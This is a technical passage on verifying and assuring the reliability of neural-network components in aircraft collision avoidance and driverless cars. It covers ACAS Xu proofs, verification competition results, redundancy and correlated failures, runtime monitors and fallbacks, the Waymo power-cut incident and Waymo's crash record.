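
The most studied example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have used adaptive stress testing to search ACAS X for near-collisions. ACAS Xu tells an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". Its designers computed a table that scores these five options for millions of situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table needed hundreds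 of gigabytes. A thinned version with 600 million numbers still took over 2 gigabytes. To run on older certified flight computers, it would have to be below about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures, partly because it smoothed the jumps between table entries. But where the table called for a turn, the network gave the same advisory in 90% to 94% of situations.

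A later collision-avoidance design used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units. Katz and colleagues checked them with Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU unit's input and output values to be inconsistent and corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases, active and inactive, only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough, because the bounds on the remaining units then determined whether each was active or inactive.

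| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores well | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
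| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
| Three other checks of consistent behaviour | Proved for 1 network each | 83 hours |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep an aircraft turning when the intruder is already far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

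### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single output, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond, so a closed-loop proof has to include the motion of both aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

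Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that no such proof was possible for the early networks. Their analysis favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could run the networks on every relevant grid point. Then they started from all near-collisions, with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height, and worked backwards one second at a time. If no path led back to a starting position outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles, the rounded system would be safe.

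Some paths did lead back that far. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found cases where the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. They could prove the rounded system safe only for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speed. Dozens of networks had passed the check that they never report "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead, but the system could still fail to prevent a collision.

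Closed-loop proofs have succeeded elsewhere. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gives guarantees for simplified collision-avoidance networks that resemble the real ones. For a system that advises climbs and descents, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead uses earlier researchers' proof that a certain range of actions is always safe, so it only has to prove that the network stays within that range. The guarantee then has no time limit, and the verifier doesn't have to follow the aircraft's motion. The method also exposed unsafe advisories, including one in which the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then reversed this to a descent at the same rate.

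### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the property on which Reluplex had given no answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track. The table shows its results on some of these problems.

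| Network's task | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small drone stable | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
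| Sorting photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but size is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units unaffected. The organisers of the 100-class problem removed the easy images, so its results understate how often a proof succeeds.

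Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. One network, which sorts small images into ten classes, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of all test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification is correct and remains so if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. With changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%. Each proof covers every possible change within the limit for one image, but at least a third of the test images have no proof, so the proofs cannot support even one nine (90%) of reliability.

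### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Littlewood and Strigini found a lack of data on false "proofs", and the competition provides some. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 wrong answers, about 3% of its answers. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 wrong answers, mainly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, in second place, gave no wrong answers, although its makers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

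These counts include invalid counterexamples, which are only false alarms. False proofs are more dangerous and harder to notice, because the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, the tool ACT claimed to have proved every property, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the organisers had already removed the images with easily found counterexamples, so a false claim would probably have gone unnoticed. Another tool, SobolBox, reports a proof when an extensive search finds no violation. Its author says this is not a real proof, but the competition counted 204 such answers as correct.

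Several tests now have answers known in advance, and some of these tests are built from the same logic puzzles as the NP-completeness proof. A better remedy would be to have each verifier output its proof so that a much simpler program could check it. The organisers hope to require this eventually.

Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers treat calculations as exact, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, with results that depend on the chip and the order of the calculations. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples that violate a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number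 of answers they counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495, most of them from SobolBox.

Running every counterexample in one fixed software environment in 2026 made results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still have no answer that holds for every machine. For a flight computer, engineers would have to either leave a margin larger than any possible rounding error or verify the arithmetic of the actual chip. At least one tool, PyRAT, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

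### Images without a specification

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write down the set of inputs for which an intruder is directly ahead and closing. No one can do this for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

Researchers therefore start from an image with a known label and prove that small changes to the image do not change the network's answer. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3^3072 versions, or about 10^1465. A proof can cover all of them, which testing could not. But they all look the same to a person. If the original image shows a pedestrian, the proof does not apply to an image of the same pedestrian a second later, let alone to one of a different pedestrian.

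Proofs can cover input changes that correspond to real movement, but only very small movements. In one competition problem, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and verifiers settled 99 of the 100 cases. For traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to describe the images. In one problem, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle from five numbers: the vehicle's distance and four that control the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as a single network with five inputs. It can then try to prove that the estimate is right for every image the generator can make from inputs within a given range. The two best tools proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted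 12. A proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it excludes glare or a vehicle on its side if the generator never produces them. Engineers also need other evidence that the generated images match what a real camera sees.

### Probabilistic certificates

For networks too large to verify exactly, randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and the leading answer has a probability p above one half. The most frequent answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

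R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The true p is unknown and has to be estimated from the copies. If all n copies give the same answer, α^(1/n) is a lower bound on p, with at most an α chance of being wrong. With 100,000 copies and α at one in a thousand, the bound is 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ. Lowering α to one in a billion, which gives the certificate itself nine nines of reliability, reduces R only to 3.53σ.

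That figure is the chance that the sampling gives a misleading result for a single image. It is not the component's failure rate, because a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. A larger σ protects against larger changes but usually makes the network less accurate, because the noise hides detail. At 100,000 runs per image and ten images a second, the network would have to run a million times every second.

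Random sampling can also give an upper bound on the share of a set of inputs that violates a property. If three billion random inputs produce no violation, the rule of three puts that share below one in a billion, with 95% confidence. But an aircraft may spend much of its time in a region that makes up only a billionth of the set.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines proof with probability for aircraft collision avoidance. A verifier first establishes which advisories the network can give in each small region of possible situations. A probabilistic model of aircraft motion then gives an upper limit on the probability of a near-collision, which is the failure that matters. The limit is only as reliable as the motion model.

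### Small controllers and monitors

Proof works best when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning, because engineers can then define a set that covers the whole operating domain. In one group of 12 competition problems, with two to six inputs, the property has to hold for every state in the range, and three tools settled all of them. Small networks or simple rules that monitor a larger component are suitable for proof for the same reason, even when proof is not feasible for the component itself.

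The set of inputs that a proof covers still has to match actual use. If one demand in 10,000 falls outside that set, the proof alone cannot show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 per demand. The simulated hill-climbing car described earlier failed at starting speeds that its proof did not cover.

The network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts comes from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The properties to be proved include stability under sensor errors and rules such as "if these readings lie in this range, the predicted life must lie in that one". Seven tools settled all 62 problems. The company presents the network as a realistic case for future aircraft, but regulators would still have to accept such proofs as evidence. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA drone in 2014, before the work on compressing its table into neural networks, and the networks that Bak and Tran found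 unsafe were an early prototype. Neither example has a service record yet against which to check the proofs.

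## Redundancy, runtime monitors and fallbacks

Nobody can yet prove that a large learned component will handle every input correctly, so engineers add a second component that does the same job, a monitor that checks the first one's outputs, or a simpler system that can take over. The combined system can be far more reliable than any of its parts, as long as they rarely fail at the same time.

### Two channels and the failures they share

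Suppose a car has two separate detectors, or channels, and brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Each misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 demands. If the misses are independent, both channels miss on 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8 of demands, or one in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers can support the claim for each channel with 30,000 failure-free demands, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

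If 1% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a power fault, that cause alone makes the pair fail on 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6 of demands, or one in a million. The pair then fails a hundred times as often as in the first calculation, and 99% of its failures are what engineers call common-cause failures.

The general formula for two channels A and B is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(A, B)

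where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is the amount by which the true chance of a joint failure exceeds the product. If both channels have the same small failure probability p, the formula is very nearly p² + ρp, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The second term outweighs the first as soon as ρ is larger than p, so at one failure in 10,000 a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the joint failure rate.

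The more reliable the channels are, the less correlated their failures need to be. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable but 1% of failures still have a shared cause, the pair becomes about ten times more reliable instead of a hundred times. A third channel exposed to the same cause hardly helps.

Channels can fail together even if they have no parts or designers in common, because some inputs are hard for every channel. Suppose each channel misses once in 20,000 demands in clear weather and once in 200 in fog, and fog accounts for 1% of demands. Each still misses about once in 10,000 demands overall. But even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss on

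0.01 × (1/200)² + 0.99 × (1/20,000)² ≈ 2.5 × 10^-7

of demands, about 25 times as often as the simple product predicts.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program and used the majority answer, hoping that the versions would fail independently. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

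Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each run produced 241 yes-or-no results. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any result differed from that of a heavily tested 28th program.

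Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%, slightly better than three nines. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

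About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at both universities made the shared ones. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one possible arrangement. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

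Their published counts also show how much voting would have helped. An average program failed 702 times in the million tests. An average group of three, counted as failing whenever at least two members failed, would have failed about 37 times. This 19-fold improvement is worthwhile, but if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed only about once.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment used a single small problem, so its 19-fold figure may not apply elsewhere.

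### Why tests cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli considered whether a better experiment could justify the assumption for flight computers. If a system fails when at least two of its three programs fail, its failure probability is

P = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

where P₁₂ is the chance that programs 1 and 2 both fail, and P₁₂₃ is the chance that all three do. If the programs are independent and each fails once in a million runs, P is about 3 × 10^-12 per run. At one run per second, that is about 10^-8 per hour, within the ultra-high reliability range. Without independence, the same three programs could have an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

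A system fails at least as often as any pair of its programs fails together. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must therefore fail together less often than that, and testing a pair to that level takes as long as testing a single component to the same level.

A shorter test can be misleading. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in ten billion hours. A 100-year test would have only an 8% chance of showing even one joint failure. Engineers who saw none might conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold. Experiments therefore can't confirm independence in ultra-reliable programs, although they can disprove it in moderately reliable ones.

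### Separately trained models

AI has made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

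Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs easily outvote. Voting did not help when two programs in a group had the same geometrical fault, and many such groups failed on 419 inputs. Using a different company's agent or a different language often made no difference, because many of the faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

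These programs were written by people, but trained networks also tend to make the same errors as each other. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, misclassifies about 24% of the photographs in a standard test. Training four copies from different random starting points and averaging their outputs reduces the error rate only to about 22%. If the copies' errors were independent, three or more of the four would be wrong together on fewer than 5% of the photographs.

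Language models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

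Developers often train networks on similar data with similar labels, so the same rare cases are missing from each data set. A second network trained on the same photographs may correct many of the first one's random errors, but it is unlikely to recognise a kind of road user that appears in none of the photographs.

### Different sensors and Mobileye's claim

Engineers can expect different types of sensors to fail differently because they work on different physical principles. A camera needs light and contrast. Radar works in darkness and fog and measures speed directly, but it gives a coarse picture and can have trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a sign. Lidar, which scans with a laser, also works in darkness and measures shapes precisely, but heavy rain and spray scatter its beam. Adding radar or lidar to a camera therefore removes darkness as an important shared cause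 of failure, though heavy rain can still degrade a camera and a lidar together.

Failures can also come from the software that interprets sensor data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it discarded its record of her movement each time. It failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and another sensor feeding the same software would probably not have saved her.

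Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tries to keep the channels separate for longer. One channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each is meant to be able to guide the car alone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the company's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that such redundancy greatly reduces the testing needed. They wrote that developers could support an error probability of 10^-9 by testing each channel on roughly 10^5 examples, instead of testing the combined system on 10^9.

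The argument assumes only that two systems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, where c is a modest constant. If each system fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail together c × 10^-10 times per hour, so c can be as high as 10 if the target is 10^-9 failures per hour. In the fog example above, c was about 25.

A limit of 10 on c means that no more than one in 10,000 of a channel's failures may coincide with a failure of the other. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 failures of one channel, with the other working every time. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. The saving in testing time therefore comes from assuming that c is small. Engineers can test this assumption on minor errors, which are much more common, but serious errors may have different causes.

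How the channels are combined also matters. If each channel falsely reports an obstacle once every 100 hours, a car that brakes whenever either channel reports one will brake needlessly about every 50 hours. Requiring both to agree would make needless braking rare, but a miss by either channel would be enough to cause a crash.

### Doer, checker and fallback

A second channel doesn't have to do the whole job. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, and many driverless-car designs divide the work between a "doer", a "checker" and a fallback. Salako and Muhammad describe an example, which repeats these steps throughout a journey:

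1. The doer, which usually contains the learned components, finds the road and other road users in the sensor data, predicts how they will move, and proposes a path and speed.
2. The checker compares the proposal with safety rules. It might use the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing to decide whether to allow the proposal or intervene.
3. A selector passes an approved proposal to the steering and brakes.
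4. If the checker intervenes, the selector rejects the proposal or gives control to the fallback, which might slow the car and stop it at the roadside.

The doer can be too complex to verify if the other parts are simple enough to prove correct. But if the checker relies on the doer's list of nearby objects, it cannot detect that a path runs into a pedestrian the doer missed. The checker therefore needs its own sensor data, processed by different software.

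A simple formula gives the crash rate of such a system:

crash rate ≈ d × (m + f) + a × f

Here d is how often the doer proposes something dangerous, m is the share of those proposals that the checker allows, a is how often the checker intervenes needlessly, and f is the chance that the fallback causes a crash. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of them. The checker also intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, and one intervention in 10,000 causes a crash, perhaps because the car behind cannot stop in time. The missed proposals and the needless interventions then each lead to about one crash per million hours.

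A stricter checker could make this car more dangerous. If it misses only 0.5% of dangerous proposals but intervenes needlessly every 20 hours, the total rises from 2 to about 5.5 crashes per million hours. To limit needless braking in the Uber car, engineers had programmed the software to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, and relied on the safety driver to act.

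m also has to be measured in situations where the doer has gone wrong. A checker that catches 99% of randomly chosen dangerous plans may catch far fewer of the doer's actual mistakes, because fog or an unusual vehicle may confuse both the doer and the checker.

### A fighter jet's automatic recovery

The US Air Force has used this kind of arrangement on F-16 fighter jets since 2014, with the human pilot as the doer. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system intervenes only when this escape path would barely clear the ground. It then takes control, flies the escape manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

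The system acts so late because its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. If it had acted earlier, pilots who regularly fly low on purpose would have switched it off. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

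Avoiding a collision is easier for Auto GCAS than for a car's checker because the ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always a safe way to avoid it. A car has no stored map of pedestrians, and no single manoeuvre is safe in all traffic. Auto GCAS could still fail if its map or position estimate were wrong.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

When no simple rule exists for judging an answer, a monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari et al., 2025) describes such a monitor for simulated vehicles that follow one another closely and read speed-limit signs. The monitor compares the colour values of a new image with those of the training images using the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the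 other. It then estimates how often resampled images would be at least as far from the training data as the new image. If the estimate is 1% or less in any of the three colour channels, the monitor marks the sign reading as unreliable, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

By design, about 1% of ordinary images will fall below a 1% threshold in each colour channel. With three channels, the monitor would raise a false alarm on between 1% and 3% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that is at least one false alarm every ten seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of these but would delay the response to a real problem.

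Another kind of monitor tracks driving conditions instead of the image. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car. Engineers start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and work backwards to conditions that make it more likely, such as fog, rain, weak lighting or a low sun. While the car drives, the monitor combines measurements of these conditions with evidence about the detector's training and testing to calculate how much to trust the detector. This gives a physical reason for slowing down, but the monitor covers only conditions that someone has listed.

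Both approaches can miss an error on an input that seems normal, such as a camouflaged pedestrian in clear daylight.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A component can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence score is below a chosen threshold. A car might then slow down, and a hospital might pass the scan to a clinician. Suppose a component makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, and 90 of those errors are among the 500 inputs with the lowest scores. If it abstains on those 500, or 5% of the inputs, it makes 10 errors on the remaining 9,500, and its error rate falls nearly tenfold, from 1% to about 0.1%.

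The next tenfold improvement is harder because the 10 remaining errors all have higher scores, and some may score as high as any correct answer. The component would have to abstain on almost everything to remove those as well.

Conformal prediction turns such scores into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the component gives a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". Developers first collect n labelled examples that the component has not trained on and give each a score for how badly the correct answer fits the component's output. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

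k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate they will accept. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than this cut-off. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The only assumption is that the new example is exchangeable with the n calibration examples, meaning that every order of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a k/(n + 1) chance of being no higher than the cut-off. This holds for any network, but a bad one will produce large and unhelpful sets.

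The guarantee also requires a lot of data at high reliability. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n, and the set has to include every possible answer. Developers therefore need at least 999 examples for an error rate of one in 1,000 and almost a billion for one in a billion. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much data, as in failure-free testing. The guaranteed error rate is an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. With exactly 999 examples and α at one in 1,000, there can be a 13.5% chance that the deployed component has more than twice that error rate.

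An average over all inputs can hide complete failure for a small group. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians in the calibration data use wheelchairs. If a component's prediction set never includes "pedestrian" for wheelchair users but always does for everyone else, it still meets a 99% guarantee. If the car then moves to a district near a hospital where 10% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the success rate drops to 90%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new examples are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

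Developers can calibrate each group separately, but they must know which groups matter and collect enough examples of each. For a target of one error in 1,000, they would need at least 999 examples of wheelchair users alone. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual input without further assumptions.

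Someone must also decide what the car does with an uncertain set. If it brakes whenever the set includes "pedestrian", raising the guaranteed success rate will usually enlarge the sets and cause more needless braking.

### The San Francisco power cut

Monitors and abstention rules depend on the fallback being safe and available. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. This is a sensible fallback when one car at a junction can't determine whether to proceed.

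Hundreds of cars met the same problem that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

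This can happen suddenly when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose the workers can answer 60 requests a minute. At 55, the wait is short. At 70, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting about five minutes each. The real capacity is not public, and Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote workers it had for each car, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Remote help also needs a data connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks too.

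Most of the cars' decisions were still correct. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them unrelated to dark signals. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

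*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo car blocked its route. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was a fallback for cars that had already stopped in the wrong place, but the event that stopped the cars also overloaded the hotline. City dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from it in June 2025.

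These stops were dangerous whether or not they caused a collision. The harm depended on how many cars stopped, where they stopped and who needed the road, so a test that counts a stationary car as safe would have missed it.

Because the cars share their software, they tend to get into trouble at the same time. Koopman told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a 98% success rate at dark traffic signals is not good enough for a fleet of 1,000 cars, because it leaves 20 in trouble at once. Shared software is also why a single fault can lead a company to recall its whole fleet.

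Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as being without power, so cars there need to ask for help less often. These changes address the known cause, but other events can stop many cars at once. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

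Koopman recommends a full-scale rehearsal of a citywide emergency in San Francisco that includes the robotaxis. The FAA requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, partly to reveal assumptions nobody has thought to check, such as that the emergency phone numbers work.

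## What the road record of driverless cars shows

Crash records measure the combined performance of a driverless car's learned components, its monitors and fallbacks, and the remote staff who help it. Waymo has published the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas: Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million).

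### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The counts below come from its published reductions and crash totals.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
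| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. A fleet that averages 8.8 serious crashes over this distance has a 2.5% chance of recording three or fewer, and one that averages 0.62 has a 2.5% chance of recording three or more. Those averages are 15% and 1% of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, so the range for the reduction is 85% to 99%. The human crash rate adds very little uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles.

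A 95% reduction means about a nineteenth as many crashes, or 1.3 nines better than human drivers. The range is 0.8 to 2 nines. For injury crashes of all kinds, the improvement is about three-quarters of a nine, which is a firmer estimate because it is based on more crashes. Waymo had one serious crash every 90 million miles, or about 2 × 10^-7 per hour at an average of 20 miles per hour.

The improvement varies widely by type of collision. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 2 with no other vehicle involved, compared with 72 expected. But it had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

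### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on city streets.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi company records a crash each time one of its own cars is in one, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make it look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

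The benchmark also has to account for location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose a city's human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city average is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 4.8. Measured against the city average, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 71% worse. Waymo weights its benchmark by the miles its cars drive in each small area. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

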